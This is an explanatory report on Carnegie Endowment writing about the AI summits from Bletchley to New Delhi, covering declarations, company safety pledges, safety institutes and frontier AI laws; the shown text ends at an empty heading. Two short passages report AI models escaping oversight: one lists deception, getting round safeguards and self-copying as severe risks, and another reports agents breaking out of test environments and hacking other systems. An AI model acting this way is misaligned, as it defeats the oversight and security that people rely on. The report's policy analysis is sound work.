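# Carnegie Endowment analysis of the global AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

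## The four summits and the Carnegie authors who wrote about them

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attend. Governments have issued a joint text at each summit, and companies have usually added their own promises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington-based think tank with centres in Europe, India and elsewhere, has followed the series closely. Its researchers advised the British hosts before the first summit, its president attended all four, and its Indian centre held events around the fourth.

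### Why governments began to meet in 2023

Researchers had worked on the safety of advanced AI for more than a decade before senior politicians took much notice. Until then, policy circles had talked mainly about "AI ethics", according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A Reuters report on Allwork.Space (2025) links the first two summits' focus on risk to the viral launch of ChatGPT in 2022. British ministers gave their own reasons in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), saying that more computing power and better model design were advancing AI at unprecedented speed and that its capabilities would only increase. The governments at Bletchley added that nobody fully understood what the most advanced models could do, which made their abilities hard to predict, and that many of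 the risks crossed borders. In the podcast interview *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, remembered hope at Bletchley about scientific breakthroughs, alongside concern that people with ill intent might use AI to develop a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

The models that caused this concern are called "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems whose abilities could cause comparable harm. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, so a frontier model from 2023 is well behind the frontier in 2026.

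### Dates, hosts and texts

Four summits have taken place, and Switzerland will host the fifth.

| Official name | Host | Dates | Main government text | Main company text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | None; ten AI companies and labs joined a session on safety testing |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments: 16 companies |
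| AI Action Summit | France (Paris) | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work: over 70 employers |
| India AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) | 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments: 13 companies |
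| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 | – | – |

The meetings differed greatly in size. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, the British hosts capped theirs at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas the French admitted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Seoul was a "mini summit" held partly online. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, chaired a virtual session of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. For New Delhi, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India counts about 600,000 people in person and twenty-two heads of state or government in the essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The Indian summit also had more than 300 exhibitors, so its attendance is not really comparable with a guest list of 100.

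Accounts of the New Delhi summit differ on when it ended. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau scheduled it for 16 to 20 February, while *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the end date as 21 February. The likely cause is that the declaration came out a day after the meeting ended. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that it was due on Friday but was released late on Saturday the 21st.

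Carnegie's signatory counts also sometimes differ from the official ones. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, reported 88 endorsements when India released its declaration. Others joined later, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Tejas Bharadwaj, also of Carnegie India, gives 92 countries plus those two organisations, which appears to count the organisations twice. For Paris, he gives 57 states in his text and 58 in his table; the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) supports 58. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than that list names. Whichever counts are used, the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed every main declaration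 except the Paris one.

Switzerland has set the date and theme of its summit, which will run for two days at the Palexpo exhibition centre under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. All six past and planned host countries were among the original endorsers at Bletchley.

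### Four kinds of document

A leaders' declaration is a text that heads of state or government agree on behalf of their countries. The clearest example is the Seoul Declaration, which opens in the name of "world leaders" and is reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts are issued in the name of participating countries more generally, but they serve the same purpose. Because every signatory has to accept every sentence, small choices of wording matter. For example, the countries that endorsed the Delhi Declaration "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without adopting it. By Singh's count, only twenty-five countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself.

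A ministerial statement comes from the ministers responsible for a subject and often goes into more technical detail than a leaders' declaration. Ministers at Seoul described the abilities that would make a frontier model a severe risk, and planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe before the Paris summit. Twenty-seven countries, including India but not China, signed that statement along with the EU. Ten countries and the EU had signed the leaders' declaration the day before, without India or China. Bharadwaj's table names India among the notable absentees from the Seoul endorsements, which is correct only for the leaders' declaration.

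A chair's statement is the host government's account of a discussion in its own words. Other participants need not sign it or agree to the wording. Britain issued several at Bletchley, including the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government attached a notice to its roundtable summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), saying that it was publishing them as chair of the summit and that they were not British policy.

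The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records a session on the second day, is the most important of these papers for the later debate. Ten countries and the EU took part with ten AI companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. The paper is the closest Bletchley came to producing a company text, though the companies did not sign a separate pledge. The same ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. China and India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but were not among the ten.

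In a company pledge, firms make the promises and the host government usually announces them. On the opening day of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed up, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to publish safety policies setting out how they would test for severe risks and respond to them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Four more companies have since joined, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

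The Paris pledge, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), concerns AI in the workplace. Its signatories promised, among other things, to involve workers' representatives in decisions about adopting AI. They were employers in general, and there were over seventy of them, according to *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) by UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that AI developers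 have tended to neglect.

None of these documents is legally binding. States take on legal duties towards one another mainly through treaties, which they usually have to ratify at home, and no summit has produced a treaty. Bharadwaj writes that countries "ratified" the Seoul Declaration, but they only signed it, and no parliament had to approve it. The texts use soft verbs such as "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" and "recognize". The Delhi Declaration repeatedly calls the initiatives it mentions voluntary, and describes several as non-binding. A government that ignores a declaration, or a company that drops a pledge, may damage its reputation, but it faces a penalty only if a law, such as the EU's AI Act, requires the same thing.

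### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched its own at the close of the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced one at the same time. The British institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready before the next generation of models arrived in 2024.

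In a typical evaluation, a developer gives the institute access to a model, and the institute's staff test whether it can do particular dangerous things. Testing before public release is called pre-deployment testing. The ministers at Seoul named two abilities that could pose severe risks. One is giving meaningful help to a non-state group that wants to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. An institute can share its findings with the developer, which may then add safeguards. The governments at Bletchley also planned to share results, when it was safe, with other countries where companies would release the model.

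The British and American institutes are not regulators, and they depend largely on companies to give them access voluntarily. Much of their other work is scientific, including developing test methods that other laboratories can repeat and exchanging data and staff. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, and the EU proposed to give the role to its AI Office, a part of the European Commission that exists under the AI Act. Alongside the Seoul Declaration, the ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to build an international network of such bodies.

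In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeping it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Bharadwaj, the institutes' work has changed too, and they now concentrate on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, help set technical standards and seek voluntary commitments from companies.

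### Carnegie and its authors

Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so it has no official view of any of the summits. Its scholars publish under their own names and can disagree about the same summit. They all speak for themselves, including Cuéllar, who runs the organisation.

Cuéllar was a justice of the California Supreme Court before he came to Carnegie. He has also served in three US presidential administrations and led Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He is one of the few people who have attended all four summits. His fullest account of them is the interview with Singh that Carnegie India published in April 2026. Carnegie India cautions that the AI-generated transcript may contain errors, so his exact phrasing there is less reliable than in an essay.

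Hadrien Pouget and Scott Singer wrote about the summits while working in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program in Washington. Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe in Brussels, specialises in European security and new technologies.

The largest group is in New Delhi. Rudra Chaudhuri directs Carnegie India. Singh, an associate fellow who works on data governance and AI, and Bharadwaj, a senior research analyst, are both in its Technology and Society Program. Their April 2026 collection has four other contributors: Konark Bhandari, a fellow, and the research analysts Shruti Mittal, Adarsh Ranjan and Charukeshi Bhatt. Singh's essay reviews the whole summit series and Bharadwaj's traces how AI safety was treated from one summit to the next, while their colleagues write about matters closer to India's own agenda, including data centres, computing power and language.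 Carnegie India was also a "knowledge partner" to one of the New Delhi summit's working groups, which Mittal and Singh disclose in a note to their essay on that group's main product.

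## Bletchley and Seoul: praise for the diplomacy, doubts about voluntary promises

A week after the first summit closed, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough". Cuéllar, Carnegie's president until 2026, was hardly a detached observer, since Carnegie had advised the hosts and was one of the few civil society groups in the closed final session with Rishi Sunak, Kamala Harris and the heads of the leading AI companies.

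### What Cuéllar praised in 2023 and what he left open

The first result in his account was a joint commitment by twenty-eight governments and leading AI companies to test advanced models for safety before release. He also welcomed the British and American safety institutes, which he expected to grow into a global network, and credited the hosts with bringing in China along with Brazil, India and Indonesia. He thought the plan for a scientific panel mattered even more than the institutes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, would lead scientists in writing a report on the abilities and risks of advanced models, and Cuéllar hoped a permanent organisation would follow.

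He also praised the trust that ministers and delegates built, which no communiqué records and which he considered arguably as important as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers were the first in their countries to hold the job, and many delegates were meeting for the first time.

Cuéllar's sense of urgency came largely from the growth in computing power. By his figures, the amount used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and the next models might use ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. One industry delegate suggested that systems arriving between 2025 and 2030 might behave in ways that people would struggle to control. The delegates had not agreed on how capable or complex a model must be to count as dangerous. Cuéllar wanted "tripwires", thresholds that would trigger closer scrutiny and restrictions for any model that crossed them.

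Open models divided the delegates. Anyone can download and modify an open model, which makes misuse more likely but may also keep a handful of companies from holding all the economic power. Cuéllar leaned towards caution and wrote of "a few puritans" who defended open release on principle. He also asked how anyone would check that countries were doing what they had agreed to do. He described this problem with the arms-control phrase "trust but verify" but offered no method for solving it.

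Another debate was whether bias, disinformation and lost jobs deserved as much attention as possible catastrophes. Cuéllar reported that it was unresolved. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, saw the agenda as flawed. They thought American technology companies had helped to tilt the discussion towards catastrophic risk, and suspected that twenty-seven countries could unite more easily around vague long-term dangers than around something as contentious as election disinformation.

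### Carnegie's work behind the scenes

According to Cuéllar, Carnegie staff argued for an international commitment to test sophisticated models before release. They also helped sketch out the idea of an AI institute and advised on how it might succeed. These conversations were private, so his account is the main evidence for them.

Carnegie made its case for a scientific panel five days before the summit. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Experts from around the world would regularly evaluate what AI could do, how fast it was improving and what risks it posed. The panel would stick to safety and security, have its own stable funding, and stay out of regulation and policymaking.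 It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who co-wrote the proposal, ran companies that the panel would have studied, so they had a direct interest in that protection.

The governments at Bletchley approved something smaller. According to the UK chair's summary, Britain's science department commissioned Bengio to chair the writing of a single "State of the Science" report, with advisers from the participating countries. Every country present welcomed the plan, so Cuéllar was right to claim broad support that included China. The report kept the proposal's main idea, that scientists should assess the evidence and leave policy to governments, but it had neither the permanence nor the independent budget that Carnegie had proposed. It is hard to tell from outside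 whether Carnegie's proposal shaped the British plan or the two developed in parallel.

### Who agreed to test what

Cuéllar incorrectly wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all signed "the joint commitment on predeployment testing". Those four countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no such commitment. The agreement on testing was a separate chair's statement issued the following day, and none of the four took part in it.

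| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Safety-testing statement, 2 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU |
| Companies | None | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI |
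| On testing | Developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Governments have a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models before and after release |

He seems to have conflated the two, taking the number of governments from the declaration and the substance from the statement. According to the British chair's summary, all the countries attending agreed to the declaration, but only "a number of countries" and the companies agreed to state-led testing before release.

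The difference was public knowledge at the time. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters on 2 November that China was not on the list for testing and had no representatives in that day's talks. When asked why, Sunak defended the decision to include China in parts of the programme and added that Britain had achieved its aim, which was to get China's signature on the communiqué. Hall and Ray, however, write that China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did attend closed government meetings on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. His attendance may help to explain Cuéllar's impression, but it did not make China a party to the testing plan.

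Even the ten countries promised less than Cuéllar's phrase "a battery of safety tests" suggests. The statement the UK government published limited their role in outside evaluation to models developed in their own countries, under their own laws. The governments planned to invest in public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". The companies were a little firmer, at least in the chair's summary, where they agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A few months later, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) of Carnegie India described the outcome more accurately in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, attributing the Bletchley promise on testing to the participating companies and not to twenty-eight governments.

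By April 2026 Cuéllar's account had changed. In the Singh and Cuéllar interview, he said it was still not certain that developers test every frontier model before release, even those that could help non-state groups mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. He did not mention his earlier claim. His later remark is hard to reconcile with a testing commitment by twenty-eight governments, but it is consistent with what the governments had endorsed.

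Some participants at Bletchley already doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that such promises "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to the chair's summary, several participants expected that governments would eventually have to put the promises into law. Another suggestion was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe. The participants left these ideas to later summits.

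### What the sixteen companies promised at Seoul

At Seoul, six months later, the British and South Korean hosts obtained much more detailed promises from companies. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and give specific examples. The company would then assess its models against those thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model reached a threshold, the company could continue only if it judged that safeguards would bring the risk back down. The pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all applied only if no safeguards could do that.

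The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report publicly on how they carried it out. Among other things, they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, explains the appeal of this design. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what a company should do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The Seoul procedure also partly provided the tripwires that Cuéllar had asked for after Bletchley.

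But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. It may withhold commercially sensitive details if it thinks publishing them would do disproportionate harm. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its risks, so it could comply by saying that they are not. Two signatories could therefore keep the same promise under very different rules. In 2025, when twenty companies had signed up, METR counted only twelve with published policies.

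Cuéllar welcomed the commitments when they came out, predicting in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that such efforts would "play a central role in strengthening effective governance". Bengio was more guarded in the same press release, saying that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary promise.

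Two years on, Cuéllar still thought the commitments had mattered. He attributed the companies' willingness partly to self-interest, since people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. He pointed out that companies can act while governments are still catching up, which can take years. But he complained that some of the promises were "framed at 20,000 feet". A company may say it will test, for example, but not which tests it will run, how far it will involve a third party, what it will publish about the results, or what it has to report, and to whom, if something goes badly wrong.

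The text mostly supports his complaint. The companies promised internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they named no particular test and accepted no duty to report serious incidents. The text is more exact about thresholds than he suggests, because it calls for worked examples and for thresholds that someone can check.

Carnegie appears not to have published a separate assessment of the Seoul summit. The closest is an essay by Mohanty and Bharadwaj, published five weeks later, which is mainly about safety institutes and whether India needs one. They noted that legal powers varied across the planned network; the EU's AI Office, for instance, could use the AI Act. They expected the network's success to depend heavily on whether its members' methods were compatible. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on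 AI Promises*, Singer (2025) described the Seoul commitments as a floor and "not a replacement for regulation". He considered it a substantial limitation that only one Chinese company had signed.

### Csernatoni's case against summit "pageantry"

Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, was much less impressed by the first two summits. She starts from the lack of a comprehensive binding treaty on AI. Without one, many bodies, including the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, have written their own principles and codes, most of which are voluntary and many of which overlap. She attributes this to bad coordination and to the "arms race" of her title, in which states and companies compete to write the rules because whoever writes them can favour their own interests.

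She sees the summits as a symptom of that race. Leaders get attention for hosting or attending, and the meetings end in symbolic declarations and unenforceable promises, so companies can "pick and choose which guidelines to follow". She fears a race to the bottom in which the pursuit of technological superiority crowds out ethics, and she worries most about military uses and mass surveillance.

She proposes dividing the work among institutions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, would continue its work on AI and human rights. The UN would focus on unequal access to AI, and the EU would promote its own approach through international organisations. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technologies and bring together the people needed to push for binding treaties. Formal arrangements between the institutions would prevent duplicated work.

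Her point about picking and choosing is good, but it needs adjusting for Seoul, where all sixteen companies accepted the same promises but can choose how to fulfil them. She gives no example of a company exploiting that freedom, though October 2024 was early to expect one because the frameworks were not due until the Paris summit.

She is less fair when she faults both summits for stopping short of rules or agreements to pause frontier AI development, since the hosts had never set out to negotiate a pause. She also puts faith in treaties, but her own account of the Council of Europe's convention on AI shows that a binding treaty can have many of the faults of a voluntary one. She offers the convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, as a model for other regions, yet she writes that it sets minimum standards with few obligations, uses vague language and has no robust mechanism for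 enforcement.

### Cuéllar's defence of the summits

Cuéllar has not answered Csernatoni by name, but Singh put much the same criticism to him in 2026, asking about unenforced declarations, promises that companies can abandon and photo opportunities for politicians. He replied that he would rather live in a world with these summits than without them. As evidence he cited the eradication of smallpox, the fall in nuclear weapons from 70,000 to around 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each involved many meetings after which people wondered whether they had achieved anything.

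These comparisons show that patient diplomacy can produce results, but they are much weaker evidence for voluntary promises. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty with binding limits, and its members agreed to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. Washington and Moscow made many of their nuclear cuts under treaties that let each side inspect the other's sites, although they also retired some weapons unilaterally. In both cases, much of the progress came through the kind of binding agreement that Csernatoni wants.

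The smallpox campaign is a better match, because the World Health Organization relied mainly on cooperation between governments, without a disarmament-style treaty. But no government stood to gain from letting smallpox spread at home, whereas a company or a state may well gain from releasing a powerful model before its rivals.

The history of the ozone layer does support Cuéllar in one respect, because it shows that a weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that put no limits on any chemical, and binding limits came two years later. Still, the Vienna convention was a treaty, and three years after Bletchley governments have not opened negotiations on one at the AI summits. Cuéllar also chose three successes, and a fair test of his argument would have to include the many diplomatic processes that produced little besides meetings.

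His list of gains and gaps is more useful than the analogies. The gains he named were the network of safety institutes, including the American one, which has survived; the UN's scientific panel on AI; the risk plans that frontier companies now keep; and transparency laws in New York and California. The institutes are the clearest product of the summits. The company plans came only partly from the summits, since METR dates the first plan to September 2023, two months before Bletchley, but many more companies committed to writing one at Seoul. The UN panel and the state laws came through other institutions.

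Besides the missing assurance on testing, he named two gaps. Countries have no framework for using AI in defence without pushing one another to automate more and more of warfare. They also haven't agreed on the few most valuable uses of AI or created a single place to get funding and technical help for them.

### Binding rules from legislatures

When Singh asked him to choose between regulation and industry self-governance, Cuéllar chose "some regulation" to solve collective action problems, "but not too much of it". He had already co-authored *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which argued that his home state could support frontier AI while dealing with its substantial risks.

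California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

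These laws turn the main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty for the largest developers. They also settle some of the points that Cuéllar found too vague, such as how quickly a company must report an incident and, in Illinois, whether outsiders will check its work. None of the three laws requires a model to pass a government test before release.

The EU has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that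 AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

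## Paris: the turn from safety to action

In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) predicted much of what happened at the Paris summit nearly seven months later. France had moved the dangers of frontier AI down its agenda and wanted to talk about openness and innovation. Pouget thought many governments would welcome this, because their biggest worry about AI was missing out on it. But he did not think France had worked out its alternative yet.

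### What Pouget expected from France

France had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, but it had also nearly sunk the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken the restrictions on powerful models. Pouget attributed this to French suspicion about who gains from talk of danger. His main evidence was a report by the government's AI commission, whose leader was also organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed catastrophic risk as hype and suggested that such fears helped to justify rules that keep newcomers out and benefit large American companies.

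One example was a US executive order that required providers of computing power to tell the government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow down foreign competitors, spy on them and entrench American dominance. Pouget pointed out that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies, which makes the commission's reading less convincing.

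President Emmanuel Macron had long wanted a European "third way" that depended on neither Washington nor Beijing. Open models suited this aim because European developers could build on them without relying on a few American suppliers. They also suited Mistral, a French start-up with a largely open-source strategy and a valuation of $2 billion. Pouget considered France a credible champion of openness, partly because China and India found France less judgmental as a partner than Washington or Brussels.

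For the summit to succeed, he argued, France had to convince other governments that it was doing more than protecting its own companies. It also needed a positive plan for handling risks, since denying them would satisfy neither the public nor the many experts who urged caution. The plan could focus on dangers that more countries felt directly, such as concentrated power, disrupted jobs and the disappearance of languages. France would then have to show that open development dealt with these better than security rules did. He also argued that France should not go back on its existing commitments, because that would antagonise allies and cause confusion.

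### What Singer hoped Chinese companies would do

Singer's hopes for Paris rested on companies. He published his article two weeks before the summit, just after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released one of the world's best open models. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed a set of AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Singer believed the Seoul commitments had directly inspired them, since some of the wording was identical. In both, companies promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and create internal structures for security.

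The Chinese companies promised more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they added a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But their text lacks the thresholds for action that the Seoul text is built around, and a promise to test a model means much less if no result would oblige the company to stop. Singer suggested that such limits might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology firms. Singer nonetheless took the Chinese promises seriously. The industry alliance behind them works under the ministry's guidance, and its earlier recommendations had formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

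He wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and to publish safety frameworks alongside their Western competitors. American and Chinese developers would then share some rules even though their governments had not agreed on any.

Only a little of this happened. According to MLex (2025), the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai and the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. That raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not join. By December 2025, METR listed published safety policies from both new American signatories and from none of the Chinese ones.

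### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

At an official side event in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's version of an AI safety institute. Four months later, Carnegie published a study of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources.

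CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. There was no sign that it would test models itself, although some of its members do. It appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year. Its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Mandarin.

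The authors thought that the Chinese leadership backed CnAISDA mainly to have a place in global discussions. But some of the people behind it are clearly worried about catastrophe, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The document they presented in Paris called for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", a subject the summit's own statement left out.

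Singer and colleagues concluded that ideas about AI safety had spread from Bletchley into Chinese institutions without a treaty, and that this route might prove more durable than rigid international agreements. That is a reasonable reading of how CnAISDA came about, but CnAISDA does no testing, so its existence is only weak evidence that the ideas have changed how Chinese companies behave. Singer and colleagues also wrote that it had yet to produce substantive safety policy at home. They were pessimistic about cooperation with the United States, which had placed one of CnAISDA's members on a trade blacklist. Their Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, has since argued for "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic.

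### What the Paris statement covered

The short text that 58 countries signed in Paris, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories announced a platform to support public-interest AI projects and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. A network of other observatories would study AI's effects on jobs.

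The Paris statement covers safety in one brief paragraph near the end. The signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and say they will keep working on information integrity and transparency. The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control or pre-deployment testing. It also contains no thresholds for severe risk, which the ministers at Seoul had planned to work out before Paris. Many companies had published safety frameworks by the deadline they agreed to in Seoul, but according to CSIS none presented its framework at the Paris summit.

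### Why the United States and the United Kingdom declined

A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see exactly what the government disagreed with. The government's explanation is consistent with the text, which has almost nothing on national security. But a vague statement is easy to sign, so the wish to stay close to the new American administration may also have played a part.

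The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no formal reasons for declining to sign the declaration. The best guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and attacked EU rules on privacy and online content for burdening smaller companies. CSIS adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

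*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a report in The Times that Washington wanted the summit statement to avoid mentioning existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement does leave out existential risk, though the French organisers would have needed little persuading to do so. It refers to the UN repeatedly and makes sustainability a priority.

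Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are missing from the Paris list as well, though their absence does not prove they refused. China signed, which surprised some observers.

### New names for the two institutes

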